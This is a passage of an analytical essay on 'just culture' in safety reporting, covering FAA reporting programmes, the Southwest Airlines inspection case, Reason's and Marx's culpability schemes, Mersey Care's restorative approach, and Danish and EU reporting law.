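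Pilots have benefited more than other workers. Norman, in *Whether Report?*, surveyed about 400 US aviation employees and interviewed some at length. He concluded that just culture had barely spread beyond pilots and dispatchers, who plan and monitor flights. Mechanics and controllers said their schemes offered few remedies other than punishment, or what felt like punishment. As many as 30 people may work on an aircraft during heavy maintenance, but one person signs for it. Norman estimated from ASRS figures that mechanics underreport by about 96%. He adjusted for the size of each group but apparently not for how often its members encounter something to report.

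Employees in all four groups Norman studied said a lack of feedback discouraged them from reporting. The circular requires an individual reply on the outcome of every accepted report, but some interviewees could recite the automated email they expected to receive. One controller replayed the recordings himself before reporting because he did not trust the committee to tell him what it had found. Norman works with the pilots' union and his respondents volunteered, so the survey is better evidence that these complaints exist than of how common they are.

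### Flight data and the pooled database

Reports cover only what somebody noticed and decided to write down. Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA), the American name for flight data monitoring, adds measurements from the aircraft. Onboard equipment records values such as altitude, airspeed, pitch, engine power and flap position throughout every flight. The airline copies the data after landing and runs software that flags values outside set limits, such as excessive speed on approach. Analysts can then count how often this happens at a particular runway, which they cannot work out from voluntary reports.

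The data do not show why a crew was flying too fast. Somebody has to ask the pilots, and FOQA restricts who can learn their names. Analysts normally work with de-identified data. A "gatekeeper", usually a pilot from the union, can link a flight to its crew, ask for an explanation and pass it on without names. Section 13.401 of the federal aviation regulations, in force since 2001, bars the FAA from using data from an approved programme in enforcement action against the airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts. This rule binds only the FAA, so pilots depend on their union's agreement with the airline for protection from their employer.

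Fewer airlines adopted FOQA than ASAP. FAA (2022) figures, probably gathered many years earlier, show 33 of 94 large airlines using FOQA and 62 using ASAP. One likely reason is that FOQA needs recording equipment and specialist analysts, while an ASAP can begin with a form and a meeting.

Both kinds of information are strongest within one company. The United crew's warning in 1974 reached only United and the FAA, and ASAP could repeat that problem if each airline kept its records to itself. The FAA therefore hired Mitre, a research organisation, to develop the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing system (ASIAS), which can search ASAP records and other safety databases together.

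When the DOT Office of Inspector General examined ASIAS in 2009, 13 major airlines took part in it. An executive board approved each query, and the results went to a joint FAA and industry group but were not made public. Analysts could measure the size of a known problem but could not yet search the data for new ones. The auditors recommended a central database of every airline's ASAP reports. The FAA accepted the recommendation but said that ASRS and ASIAS already let it look for trends. The auditors replied that ASRS did not receive all ASAP reports and that ASIAS did not include every airline. The airlines objected to a central database mainly because confidential information might leak.

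### When the company breaks the rules

Companies violate safety rules too, for instance by missing a mandatory inspection. An airline that discovers such a lapse has to choose, like a pilot, between telling the FAA and hoping that nobody notices. The FAA's Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program gives it a reason to tell. Under the programme's terms the FAA forgoes a fine if:

- the company reports promptly, before the FAA learns of the violation in some other way (though it can still disclose a violation that came to light through ASAP);
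- the violation was inadvertent and casts no doubt on the company's fitness to operate;
- the company stops the violation as soon as it discovers it;
- the company makes a lasting correction that satisfies the FAA.

If the company has an ASAP, the FAA can accept retraining for an employee as all or part of the correction, but only if it finds that the employee's actions were the whole cause and that the company's procedures were sound. Without that limit, an airline could disclose a faulty maintenance system and offer to retrain a mechanic instead of fixing the system.

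Until 2015 the FAA issued a formal notice or letter even after a successful disclosure. It dropped that requirement and the one for letters on accepted ASAP reports on the same day, as part of a broader change in enforcement policy. The new policy, first called the Compliance Philosophy and now the Compliance Program, covers both disclosed violations and those the FAA finds itself.

Under this policy, an inspector who finds a violation first asks what would bring the person or company back into compliance and prevent a repeat. If the cause was a simple mistake, a flawed procedure or a gap in training, and those responsible are willing and able to correct it, the FAA can accept the correction and close the case. It keeps fines and suspensions for reckless or intentional violations and for people or companies that refuse or fail to correct a problem. Repeated violations may also lead to enforcement.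 The FAA expected the change to increase reporting by employees.

### Southwest Airlines

In March 2007 Southwest Airlines told its local FAA office that it had missed mandatory inspections for fatigue cracks in the fuselages of some of its Boeing 737s. The FAA later alleged that 46 aircraft had made nearly 60,000 flights while overdue for inspection, and 1,451 more after the airline discovered the lapse. The terms of voluntary disclosure required Southwest to stop flying the aircraft until it had inspected them, but the FAA's principal maintenance inspector for the airline, Douglas Gawadzinski, let it keep flying them.

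Bobby Boutris, an inspector who worked under Gawadzinski, discovered the problem that month while watching overnight maintenance at Chicago's Midway Airport. AviationPros' *FAA Blasted on Safety* (2008) reports that he saw mechanics repairing a crack on a Southwest aircraft and found that the plane was overdue for inspection and still in service. He learned only later that Southwest had already told his supervisor. Boutris had also recommended tougher action over Southwest's failure to follow safety rules. The Los Angeles Times (2008) reports that Gawadzinski instead had a "letter of concern" sent to the airline, and that later inspections found the faults had not been corrected.

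Inspectors traced the overdue flights through the airline's records, and Gawadzinski's manager called for an investigation in early April 2007. The manager later told Congress that the FAA removed him from his post within days. The DOT Office of Inspector General testified that the FAA's internal reviews had found Gawadzinski complicit as early as April 2007. But the FAA did not propose a fine until March 2008, after Boutris and a fellow inspector, Douglas Peters, had taken the matter to Congress.

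The proposed fine was $10.2 million, a record according to PBS's *FAA Inspectors Claim Agency Was Lax on Safety Enforcement*, and Southwest settled for $7.5 million in 2009. The fine covered the 46 aircraft with overdue fuselage inspections, but a congressman's press release, reproduced in Vote Smart's *Mitchell Blasts FAA Officials*, alleged violations on as many as 117 aircraft, some lasting 30 months.

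Critics saw the affair as regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Boutris and Peters testified that the FAA treated airlines as its customers. Representative James Oberstar, who chaired the House committee that held the hearing, described the affair as a systematic breakdown of oversight rather than the work of a single rogue official. The Daily Herald reported that Calvin Scovel, the Department of Transportation's inspector general, told the committee that the local office had developed an "overly collaborative relationship" with Southwest.

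Nicholas Sabatini, the FAA's head of safety, apologised to the committee and the public and said that he was ultimately responsible for his staff. Defense Daily's *Public Airing of Southwest Maintenance Lapses* reports that he also called one of the whistleblowers a hero. He responded to the charge of regulatory capture by keeping the disclosure programme but tightening it, for instance by having senior airline officials make the disclosures. Two outside reviews also raised concerns about the programme but did not call for its abolition. The Independent Review Team (2008), a panel appointed by the Secretary of Transportation, proposed "adjustments" to the FAA's approach. It was concerned, among other things, that accepting the same disclosure from a company twice would weaken the company's incentive to fix the problem the first time. The DOT Office of Inspector General wrote in 2009 that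 it did not want a return to reliance on fines, but that partnership without strong oversight could turn into automatic amnesty.

Since 2011, an FAA regulation has required former inspectors to wait two years before they can deal with the agency on behalf of an airline they used to oversee. In 2012 Congress passed a law requiring the FAA to verify that companies had made the corrections they promised when they disclosed a violation. The same law set up an office in the FAA to investigate whistleblowers' complaints, so that an inspector in Boutris's position would no longer depend on the supervisor he was complaining about.

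The case partly supports the charge of regulatory capture. A disclosure that should have led to aircraft being grounded instead let Gawadzinski treat the matter as settled, and the inspector who objected worked for him. The FAA also responded slowly, so it is hard to blame him alone. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Aviation Safety Oversight Hearing* (2008), the FAA's later audits led other airlines to ground aircraft while they checked their compliance. Those groundings do not show that other FAA offices had been lenient on purpose.

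The case is weaker evidence against leniency itself. The programme's terms forbade what Gawadzinski allowed, and an inspector willing to ignore those terms could also have declined to recommend a fine under a stricter policy. FAA inspectors uncovered the overdue flights, so the agency as a whole had not been captured. The more specific weakness was that one official could accept a disclosure without an independent check that the violation had stopped.

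An ASAP committee's decisions need three people, but this may not provide that check, because all three may want to keep the programme running. In El Paso, the FAA's member had also worked for the airline. Confidentiality makes undue leniency hard for outsiders to detect. Boutris and his colleagues could inspect Southwest's maintenance records, but confidentiality rules kept the auditors of the El Paso case from seeing airlines' files when they tried to find out whether ASAP committees had accepted other accidents. The FAA had no national data to give them.

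## Deciding which acts deserve punishment

After the mechanic's death in El Paso, the review committee accepted the two pilots' report, while an FAA inspector thought the pilots had been reckless. Both applied a rule that excluded reckless acts, but the rule did not help them decide whether this act was reckless. An organisation needs a procedure for making that decision. Two such procedures are well known. James Reason published a decision tree in 1997. David Marx, an aircraft engineer who later took a law degree, developed a risk-based scheme and introduced it to American hospitals.

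### Reason's decision tree

Reason meant the tree for accidents and serious incidents that nearly became accidents. Several people may have done something unsafe, so the investigator goes through the questions in order, separately for each act.

1. **Did the person intend both the act and the harm?** If so, it is sabotage or something like it, and probably a matter for the courts.
2. **Had the person taken alcohol or drugs that impair performance?** This is highly culpable, though less so if there was a medical reason. In 1975 the co-pilot of a Boeing 747 approaching Nairobi misheard a clearance to 7,500 feet as 5,000 and set the autopilot to level out about 300 feet below the airfield. The crew came out of cloud little more than 200 feet above the ground, and the captain recovered. The co-pilot had been treating himself for a tapeworm with unauthorised drugs that caused drowsiness. Reason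 classes this as substance abuse "with mitigation".
3. **Was the person knowingly breaking safe operating procedures?** If so, the investigator checks whether the procedures were available, workable, intelligible and correct. Breaking a good procedure may be reckless. Breaking a bad one to get the job done is a "system-induced violation". For a slip or lapse, the question is whether the person was already breaking a rule when it happened, because that makes errors both likelier and more dangerous.
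4. **Would a similar person have done the same?** This is the substitution test, which Reason took from Neil Johnston. The investigator imagines someone with comparable qualifications and experience in the same position, seeing events as they looked at the time. Colleagues can also ask themselves whether they could be sure of not making the same error. If a peer might well have made it, the error is probably blameless. If not, the investigator looks for gaps in training, selection or experience before considering negligence.
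5. **Does the person have a history of unsafe acts?** A history does not make this act more culpable, but it may point to retraining or a different job.

The order of the last questions protects people who would be blamed under the substitution test alone. For example, a technician wired a signal box in a way that a properly trained technician would not have, and his faulty wiring contributed to the rail crash at Clapham Junction in London. But he was largely self-taught and nobody had supervised him adequately, so Reason attributes the error to the system.

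Reason thought the most obvious place to draw the line was between substance abuse without a medical excuse and with one. The cases below it, down to the possibly negligent error, are a grey area in which "careful judgement must be exercised". He considered everything further down blameless unless there were aggravating facts. The tree is therefore clear about saboteurs, drunk pilots and ordinary slips, but much less clear about people who broke a good rule or made a mistake that their peers would not have made. Airlines have adopted its questions, though, and a Vietnam Airlines guide includes the substitution test and the question about repeated errors.

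### Marx's three behaviours

*Patient Safety and the “Just Culture”* (Marx, 2001), a primer for hospital executives, began with four overlapping labels: human error, negligence, recklessness and knowing violation. Marx later settled on three behaviours, which he described in a 2007 PSNet interview, *In Conversation with...David Marx, JD*. ECRI's guide for hospitals, *The Differences Between Human Error, At-Risk Behavior, and Reckless Behavior Are Key*, gives the response that matches each behaviour.

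- **Human error** is inadvertent. Managers console the person and redesign the system.
- **At-risk behaviour** is a choice whose risk the person does not see, or wrongly believes to be insignificant or justified. Managers coach the person and remove whatever makes the shortcut attractive.
- **Reckless behaviour** is the conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Managers consider disciplinary action, up to dismissal.

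A knowing breach of a rule can be at-risk behaviour if the person did not recognise the danger. Marx had a practical reason for classifying it this way. One US airline found that over half of its maintenance mishaps involved a knowing violation of company policy, and at least one carrier found the same for its pilots' errors. Most of the maintenance violations had become normal practice, and the workforce did not know how much these violations raised the risk. An airline that disciplined every knowing violation would threaten the people involved in most of its mishaps.

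Marx gave the example of a hospital worker who draws blood from an irritated patient early in the morning. She knows she must label the tubes at the bedside, but she wants to turn the lights off for the patient, so she labels them at the nurses' station. There she picks up a stray tube of someone else's blood and labels that too, and the patient has a bad transfusion reaction. If the worker expects punishment for breaking the rule, he suggests, she may say she followed the procedure and has no idea how the mix-up happened. The hospital then learns nothing about why people label tubes in the wrong place.

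Negligence has no category of its own among the three behaviours, and the omission was deliberate. Marx wrote in 2001 that most companies were willing to discipline someone who should have been aware of a risk but was not, such as a doctor who writes 100 mg when he means 10. The American Law Institute had defended punishing negligence, arguing that it gives people an extra motive to take care. The counterargument is that the threat of punishment cannot deter someone from taking a risk they are unaware of. Marx added that the threat also keeps the doctor from reporting the error. Reason was less decided and left possibly negligent errors in his grey area.

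### One descent under both schemes

Suppose a controller clears an airliner to descend to 8,000 feet. The captain reads the number back correctly but dials 6,000 into the autopilot, and the first officer glances at the display without noticing the error. The controller sees the aircraft pass 7,600 feet and calls the crew, who climb back to 8,000. No other aircraft is near. The table covers only the captain's part in this event and changes one fact at a time.

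| What changes | Reason's tree | Marx's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Blameless error | Human error: console |
| The airline's roster left him exhausted | Blameless error, if the panel imagines an equally tired pilot | Human error: console |
| He broke a rule by flying when he knew he was unfit | Possibly reckless violation | At-risk if he believed he could cope, reckless if he knew he could not |
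| He skipped a workable checklist that most crews skip | Possibly reckless violation | At-risk: coach |
| He skipped a checklist that nobody has time to complete | System-induced violation | At-risk: coach |
| The aircraft hits another and people die | Blameless error | Human error: console |

Reason's tree has no box for fatigue, so it is considered in the substitution test, where the result depends on which pilot the panel imagines in the captain's place. A rested pilot would probably have caught the wrong number, while a pilot on the same run of early starts might not have. Johnston's wording emphasises how events looked to those involved, which favours comparing the captain with the tired pilot. A panel that compared him with a rested one could find him negligent because of his employer's roster.

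The schemes diverge if the captain chose to fly knowing that he was too tired to do so legally. He was then already breaking a rule when his hand slipped, so Reason's third question leads towards a finding of recklessness. Under Marx's scheme, the panel has to find out what he thought about the danger. That may be fairer, but only the captain can give that evidence, and a captain who knows the scheme will say that he felt fine.

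The verdicts differ most for the skipped checklist. Suppose it requires the first officer to read the selected altitude aloud, and most crews at the airline skip this step because nothing has ever gone wrong. Under Reason's questions, this is a possibly reckless violation, since the procedure was good and the crew knew it. He did allow that routine shortcuts can become automatic rather than deliberate, and a lenient panel could excuse the captain on that ground. Under Marx's scheme, the usual response is coaching. ECRI says a reckless person knows that others do not behave this way, so the group's habits help determine whether an act is reckless.

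Marx said in the PSNet interview that doctors on ward rounds probably met hand-washing standards only about half the time, and that hospitals had come to accept this, although it looked reckless to outsiders. He thought that local culture ultimately determines what counts as reckless, and that a hospital can declare a practice reckless only if it then acts on the declaration. An airline that ignores skipped checklists for long enough turns a reckless act into an at-risk one. Coaching the captain is still probably right, since his managers tolerated the habit, but somebody has to judge the managers as well.

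### Why the outcome should not decide

Both schemes would treat the captain's slip the same way whether or not people died, but many real disciplinary systems would not. Even the FAA's waiver of penalties for people who report to ASRS does not apply after an accident.

Marx describes a points system that Parkland Hospital in Dallas used for nurses who made medication errors. A nurse could get up to 5 points for the type of error, 6 for the way the drug was given and 6 for the class of drug. The hospital then added 5 points if the patient was unharmed, 15 for moderate injury, 25 for severe injury and 70 for death. A nurse with more than 55 points could be dismissed. The worst possible error that harmed nobody scored 22, enough for a written warning, while any error that killed a patient scored at least 70. A careful nurse could therefore be dismissed because a patient died, even though a nurse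 who made an error while drunk could keep her job if the patient was unharmed.

Marx objected that people control their choices but not the consequences of their errors. Punishment can deter someone from drinking before a shift, but it has little or no effect on someone who never meant to make a mistake. A "no harm, no foul" attitude also leaves dangerous people alone until they cause harm. One example is a surgeon who skips the safety check before operations but has not yet operated on the wrong side of a patient. Under Marx's scheme, a hospital would respond to that surgeon the same way whether or not a patient had been injured.

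Criminal law takes outcomes into account, so a drunk driver who kills someone faces a heavier sentence than one who hits a wall. Marx accepted that a society may want this. But an airline deciding what to do about a captain is trying to prevent the next accident, and victims can get compensation from other sources. An act's outcome is some evidence of how dangerous the act was, but it adds little once investigators have the flight data and the captain's account.

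A rule that tells reviewers to ignore an act's outcome does not stop the outcome from influencing their judgment. Caplan, Posner and Cheney tested this influence in *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care* (1991). They took 21 cases in which a patient had been injured under anaesthesia and wrote a second version of each, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. They divided the versions at random into two sets and had 112 practising anaesthetists, who did not know the purpose of the study, rate the care. When the injury was changed from temporary to permanent, the share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points. When it was changed from permanent to temporary, the share rose by 28 points.

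This is outcome bias, in which a worse result makes the same decision look worse. Hindsight bias, the tendency to think afterwards that the result was foreseeable, also makes the decision look worse. The anaesthetists were rating care rather than choosing penalties, and every patient in the study had suffered some injury, so it did not compare harm with no harm. But they were experts judging their own kind of work, much like the peers in Reason's substitution test. If pilots know that the captain who dialled 6,000 hit another aircraft, they are likely to be surer that they would have noticed the wrong number. An airline could give the panel only the facts up to the moment of the error, but this would not work for a crash that everyone has seen on the news, as it would for an obscure altitude deviation.

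### Who draws the line

Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher and former airline pilot, makes the more basic objection that people decide where the line between acceptable and unacceptable conduct falls, so it matters who has the power to draw it and what they stand to gain. Reason and Marx instead treat culpability as something that a careful investigator can find in the facts. *Restorative Just Culture* (2019), a paper by Kaur, de Boer and colleagues, including Dekker, calls schemes like theirs "retributive" and says that they leave unresolved who draws the line. It adds that such schemes take the fairness of the rules for granted, and that whether a punishment seems just depends partly on a person's place in the hierarchy.

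Marx himself provides some of the best support for this. His company shows hospital staff a scenario in which a nurse or, in another version, a doctor fails to wash their hands. He told PSNet that the answers about accountability were "radically different" between the two versions.

In the case of the descent, whether the captain is punished may depend on whether the checklist was workable. The managers who wrote it have an interest in saying it was, because otherwise they are at fault, while the airline's other pilots have an interest in saying it wasn't, because most of them skip it too. Reason suggested a jury of the person's peers, which would take the decision away from the managers but give it to people who also have a stake in the outcome. An ASAP committee is better because it includes the union and the regulator as well as the company, though it isn't disinterested either.

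Reason had argued for having a line more than a decade before Dekker published this objection. Besides the loss of credibility that an amnesty would cause, he argued that morale suffers when staff see reckless colleagues go unpunished, and that such colleagues endanger the people who work beside them. His argument depends on how punishment affects everyone else, and he gave no figures for that effect. He did not claim that punishment reforms anyone, and his summary of the psychology was that delayed punishment generally fails to improve behaviour and breeds resentment.

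Dekker and Reason disagree less than they seem to. Dekker has a strong objection to managers who use a flow chart to make their own decision look objective, but he does not show that staff would be content to work beside a reckless colleague. Reason shows why an organisation needs to be able to remove that colleague, but does not settle who should decide. He conceded that a wholly just culture is almost certainly unattainable, and hoped for one in which most people believe that justice will usually be done. That belief depends at least as much on who sits on the panel as on the order of the questions in the flow chart.

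Some people in aviation are also frustrated with the charts. Tony Licu, head of safety at EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic management organisation, complains in its magazine issue *Just Culture…Revisited* (2023) that the industry complicates a simple matter of fairness by inventing flow diagrams and substitution tests. He still wants no tolerance for gross negligence or wilful misconduct. And the definition of just culture that EUROCONTROL promotes protects actions "commensurate with" a person's experience and training. Judging that requires comparing the person with similar people, much as the substitution test does.

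### Restorative just culture

In Dekker's alternative, those involved in an incident ask who was hurt, what they need, and who is obliged to meet that need. The idea comes from restorative justice, which schools and youth courts have used to bring offenders and victims together. Staff, patients or passengers, families, managers, unions and regulators may all take part. Under this approach, accountability means giving an account of what happened and taking on a duty for the future, rather than accepting a penalty.

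Suppose the airliner's crew had to pull up sharply and a flight attendant broke her leg. She needs treatment, and probably an explanation from the captain. The captain may need support before he can fly well again, and he might owe other crews a frank account of how he dialed the wrong number. The airline owes all of them a checklist that people will use. The airline can identify these needs and obligations without classifying the captain's act. But if he had been drinking, it would still have to decide whether he could return to the cockpit, and answering the three questions would not settle that.

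Mersey Care, a National Health Service (NHS) trust based around Liverpool, began using the approach in 2016. It had about 8,000 staff on more than 80 sites and provided community and mental health care, including secure hospitals. In 2014 it had a notably high number of disciplinary cases. Staff feared blame, and half of the clinical staff said they felt inhibited from speaking out about adverse events. Managers often suspended people during investigations. They meant this as a neutral precaution, but staff saw it as punishment.

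Over 18 months the trust replaced many investigations with conversations among everyone affected. It removed judgemental language from its policies, trained volunteers to promote the new approach, and began reviewing incidents within 72 hours instead of five working days. It also stopped suspending staff unless there was evidence of a threat. Managers still had to decide who fell under that exception.

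Kaur and colleagues evaluated the change immediately afterwards. They spent nine days at the trust, interviewed mainly executives and senior managers, and examined its accounts and personnel data. They adjusted the costs for inflation and for the other organisations the trust had acquired.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Disciplinary and suspension cases in two operational units | 66 | 37 |
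| Staff requests for face-to-face counselling, yearly average | 283 | 378 |
| Corrected salary costs in each of two years | £157m, £157m | £143m, £154m |

Reports of adverse events rose by between 7% and 18% a year from 2014 to 2017. The evaluation estimates that the trust saved £4 million a year in salaries and about £1 million more in legal and termination costs. It attributes half of this total to the new culture, or £2.5 million, which is roughly 1% of the trust's total costs. That share is an assumption, which the evaluation describes as conservative, but the accounts don't show how much of the saving the new culture produced.

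These figures cover only one trust before and after the change, so we cannot tell how much of the fall was due to the new approach and how much to other changes in those years. Mersey Care was also taking part in a national programme to retain staff, for example. It had adopted the new approach when its number of disciplinary cases was unusually high, and unusually high numbers often fall on their own. Comparison with a similar trust that kept its old methods would have shown how much of the fall to expect anyway.

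Some of the measures are weak for other reasons. A freeze on suspensions reduces their number whether or not staff feel safer. The rise in reports suggests more openness only if the number of incidents stayed about the same. The authors assumed it did, and the period they chose begins before the reforms. Most of the drop in salary costs came in a single year. None of the figures in the table measures harm to patients.

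Three of the paper's authors also had a stake in its findings. Dekker had developed the approach, Joe Rafferty was Mersey Care's chief executive, and Amanda Oates was its director of workforce. According to the paper, the researchers had no part in carrying out the changes. But NHS England (2021) described the trust as working with Dekker on a study "highlighting the economic case" for just culture, which suggests that the trust and Dekker expected to find one.

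Northumbria University later reported larger falls at Mersey Care, of 85% in disciplinary investigations and 95% in suspensions, while the workforce grew by 135%. The figures come from an announcement of training courses that the university runs with the trust. Falls that large are hard to attribute to chance. They are good evidence that a big employer can discipline far fewer people and keep operating, but much weaker evidence that its patients are safer as a result.

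## Protecting safety reports from prosecutors and courts

An employer such as Mersey Care can decide not to discipline its staff, and the FAA can decide not to fine a pilot, but neither can promise that a prosecutor won't press charges. Many countries make it a crime to endanger an aircraft through carelessness, and their prosecutors don't need a regulator's consent to bring a case. These decisions don't bind civil courts either. If the families of crash victims sue an airline, a judge can order it to hand over documents, including reports that pilots wrote for a review committee.

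US courts have disagreed about whether to protect such reports. After an American Airlines jet hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, in 1995, a federal court in Florida gave the airline's ASAP reports qualified protection from the families' lawyers. After a Comair jet crashed at Lexington, Kentucky, in 2006, a federal court there refused Comair the same protection. NASA avoids much of the problem by keeping no names, but airlines need names to retrain pilots.

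### The balancing test

Annex 13 protects records from accident and incident investigations, such as cockpit voice recordings, witness statements and investigators' opinions. A country may not release them for purposes other than the investigation unless an authority it designates, often a court, decides that the benefit outweighs the likely harm to that investigation and future ones.

Annex 19 extends similar protection to the reports and flight data that airlines and regulators collect when there has been no accident. It allows exceptions when the facts reasonably suggest gross negligence, wilful misconduct or a crime, when the administration of justice requires disclosure, or when safety requires it. In the last two cases, the benefits of disclosure must also outweigh the harm to the future supply of information.

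A judge applying this test has more concrete evidence for disclosure than against it. The prosecutor can explain what a particular report would prove. The harm from disclosure is that other people may not write reports in later years, and nobody can show those missing reports to a court. Neither annex keeps the investigators' final report from prosecutors, because countries publish it.

### Denmark's law of 2001

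Denmark went further by writing immunity into its aviation law, which made the immunity binding on prosecutors as well as the regulator. Under the old law, aircraft owners and pilots had to report anything that affected airworthiness, and pilots sent the regulator some other reports voluntarily. The law didn't protect owners or pilots from prosecution, and journalists could ask to see their reports.

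In autumn 1997 journalists obtained reports from one Danish airline. According to the official notes to the reform bill, in Folketinget's *Forslag til Lov om ændring af lov om luftfart* (2000), pilots at Danish airlines filed 356 reports in 1996, 205 in 1997, 179 in 1998 and 139 in 1999. Fear of disclosure probably doesn't explain the whole fall, although the regulator said it did. Pilots had been filing about 30 reports a month, so even if they had all stopped at the beginning of September 1997, the total for the year would have fallen by about 120, not 151. But reporting kept falling for two more years, and the notes mention no change in penalties that could explain it. The figures are fairly good evidence that publicity can stop people from reporting even when the risk of punishment stays the same.

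Air traffic controllers were more worried about prosecution. In 2000 the chairman of their association described the problem on prime-time television, according to a guide to just culture by GAIN Working Group E, an aviation industry group. Parliament's transport committee then asked the association to explain its case. The transport minister introduced a bill that December, and parliament passed it on 3 May 2001. It had three parts:

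- **A duty to report.** Pilots, controllers, mechanics, airports and others must report listed kinds of event. Failing to do so can bring a fine or up to four months in prison.
- **Immunity.** A person who reports as required cannot be punished under aviation law for the event. Everyone involved who reports in time gets this protection, whoever reports first.
- **Secrecy.** Officials who disclose a report to outsiders commit a crime.

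The drafters argued that a duty to report would achieve little without the other two parts. Often only the pilot knows that something went wrong, so a pilot who says nothing runs almost no risk of being caught. Forcing people to report their own offences and then punishing them for what they wrote could also breach the European Convention on Human Rights, and the immunity removed that conflict. It also gave people a reason to report promptly, because a pilot who keeps quiet about an error can still be prosecuted if the controller reports it.

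The drafters considered removing names from the reports and leaving them open to the public, but decided that Danish aviation was too small for this to work. To hide who was involved, the regulator would also have had to delete the aircraft type, flight number and airports, which would have left little to analyse. The regulator also wanted to be able to call the reporter with questions, as ASRS analysts do.

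The immunity does not cover accidents, or events that created a concrete danger of one, which people must report to the accident investigators instead. Nor does it cover flying drunk or without a licence. The drafters expected most of the offences it covered to carry fines of only 1,500 to 3,000 kroner.

Danish law probably gives reporters immunity even for gross negligence, provided that it caused no accident or concrete danger, though accounts differ. According to the bill's notes, immunity on that condition covers even intentional or grossly negligent acts, and the text that parliament passed, in Folketinget's *Forslag til Lov om ændring af lov om luftfart* (2001), contains no exception for gross negligence. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) states that the law grants no immunity for gross negligence, and a Social Democrat told parliament much the same during the debate.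 SKYbrary draws on an article by the head of incident investigation at Naviair, the Danish air traffic control company, and may be describing the company's own rules. Naviair's investigators give managers a reporter's name only in cases of gross negligence, substance abuse or doubtful competence.

Secrecy was more controversial than immunity. At the bill's first reading (Folketinget, 2001), Margrete Auken of the Socialist People's Party asked what had become of the freedom of information act. She suspected that the bill protected the industry more than its pilots. Søren Kolstrup of the Red-Green Alliance suggested keeping individuals anonymous while giving the public some access, for instance through status reports. The minister replied that an ordinary exemption from the freedom of information act could not reassure anyone, because officials could still choose to release reports.

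Denmark's parliament kept the secrecy but added a clause requiring the regulator to publish reports on the information it received. Parliament later extended the immunity to reports made under EU rules. The same amendment repealed the subsection containing the publication requirement and left it to the minister to make rules on publication.

### Counting the Danish reports

The most dramatic figure for the reform is a rise in air traffic control reports from 15 to 980. GAIN Working Group E attributes this figure to Peter Majgård Nørbjerg, Naviair's head of incident investigation. The group's guide gives slightly different figures in different places and is unreliable on dates. It dates the change in the law to June 2001 on one page and the proposal for it to 2002 on another. Denmark published its own figures in an ICAO paper for an international conference, *Implementation of a Mandatory,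 Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003).

| What the figure counts | Before | After | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air traffic control reports | 15 in the previous year | 980 in the first year | GAIN Working Group E |
| The same, elsewhere in the guide | About 15 a year | More than 900 in the first year | GAIN Working Group E |
| Losses of separation, in which aircraft came too close | 15 in the previous year | 40–50 in the first year | GAIN Working Group E |
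| Air traffic reports to the regulator | Not given | About 870 in 2002 (24% of 3,617) | ICAO |
| Pilots' operational reports | Not given | Up by more than 75% | ICAO |

The figures after the reform agree reasonably well. Denmark's total of about 870 covers the calendar year 2002, while Naviair's first year probably began in 2001. The earlier figure of 15 is less clear, because it appears both as the total number of reports and as the number of losses of separation. Both can be right only if controllers had reported nothing except losses of separation. In that case, 980 covers a much wider range of events than 15 did, because the new rules also required reports of radio failures, departures from procedure and other lesser problems. Reported losses of separation roughly tripled.

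A tripling is still a large effect for a single year, and losses of separation are among the most important events. The other 900 or so reports were useful too. Across the whole system, analysts found many cases that might have led to an aircraft entering a runway without permission, and the regulator and service providers acted on them.

The pilots' figures are harder to interpret. About 69% of the reports in 2002, or 2,500, came from flight operations. If that was a 75% increase, pilots would have filed about 1,400 reports a year under the old system, ten times the 139 given for 1999 in the bill's notes. The figures in the two documents must measure different things.

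The figures also can't be used to separate the effect of immunity from the effects of the other changes. Reporting became compulsory and secret at the same time. Naviair wrote to every controller, held briefings to address their doubts about confidentiality, set up a department with six investigators and recording specialists, and let controllers report from any computer. It also told people who filed reports what its investigation had found. The fall in pilots' reports after 1997 is separate evidence that secrecy affects reporting, but there is no similar evidence for immunity alone.

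### The European regulation

EU Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015, gave member states a common reporting system. Staff must report listed events that may pose a significant safety risk, and they can report anything else voluntarily. They must make a mandatory report within 72 hours of becoming aware of the event, and their organisation then has another 72 hours to notify the authorities. If the organisation finds an actual or potential safety risk, it must send preliminary results of its analysis within 30 days, and final results normally within three months.

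The regulation wrote EUROCONTROL's definition of just culture into law. Employers may not penalise staff on the basis of a report they wrote or one in which a colleague named them. The protection does not cover wilful misconduct, or cases where someone shows a "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk" and a profound failure of professional care that causes foreseeable damage or seriously compromises safety. Ordinary negligence remains protected.

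Each organisation must consult staff representatives and adopt internal rules on just culture. Each country must name a body that employees can complain to if an employer breaks the rules, for example by denying a controller a promotion for filing a report. Employees can also inform the European Commission.

The regulation bars member states from bringing proceedings over inadvertent offences that they know about only from a report, but this protection is subject to national criminal law. A country can give more protection, as Denmark does, or it can keep a criminal law that punishes simple negligence. Pont (2019), in *Managing a Pragmatic Just Culture Implementation*, concludes that the courts ultimately decide where the line between acceptable and unacceptable conduct falls, although few cases are likely to reach a prosecutor. He also found that four years after the regulation took effect,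 some organisations still did not understand just culture or comply with the rules.

### Überlingen and the Zurich near misses

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner and a DHL cargo jet collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, in airspace run by the Swiss air traffic control company Skyguide. All 71 people aboard died, many of them children. Peter Nielsen was the only controller working while a colleague rested, and maintenance had disabled some of his equipment. In February 2004 Vitaly Kaloyev, who had lost his wife and two children in the collision, went to Nielsen's home and killed him.

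In September 2007 a court at Bülach, near Zurich, convicted four Skyguide managers of negligent homicide and acquitted four other employees. Three of the managers received suspended prison sentences and the fourth was fined. A criminal court can therefore convict people other than the last person to make a mistake. The court did not have to decide whether Nielsen was also guilty, because he had died.

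Swiss prosecutors later brought cases against controllers over near misses in which nobody was hurt. EUROCONTROL published an account by Fabian Hummel, one of those controllers, and Marc Baumgartner, a former president of the international controllers' federation. On 15 March 2011, while Hummel was the controller at Zurich, two airliners began taking off at the same time on crossing runways. One crew saw the danger and stopped. Investigators published their report in 2012, and prosecutors used it to charge Hummel in 2014.

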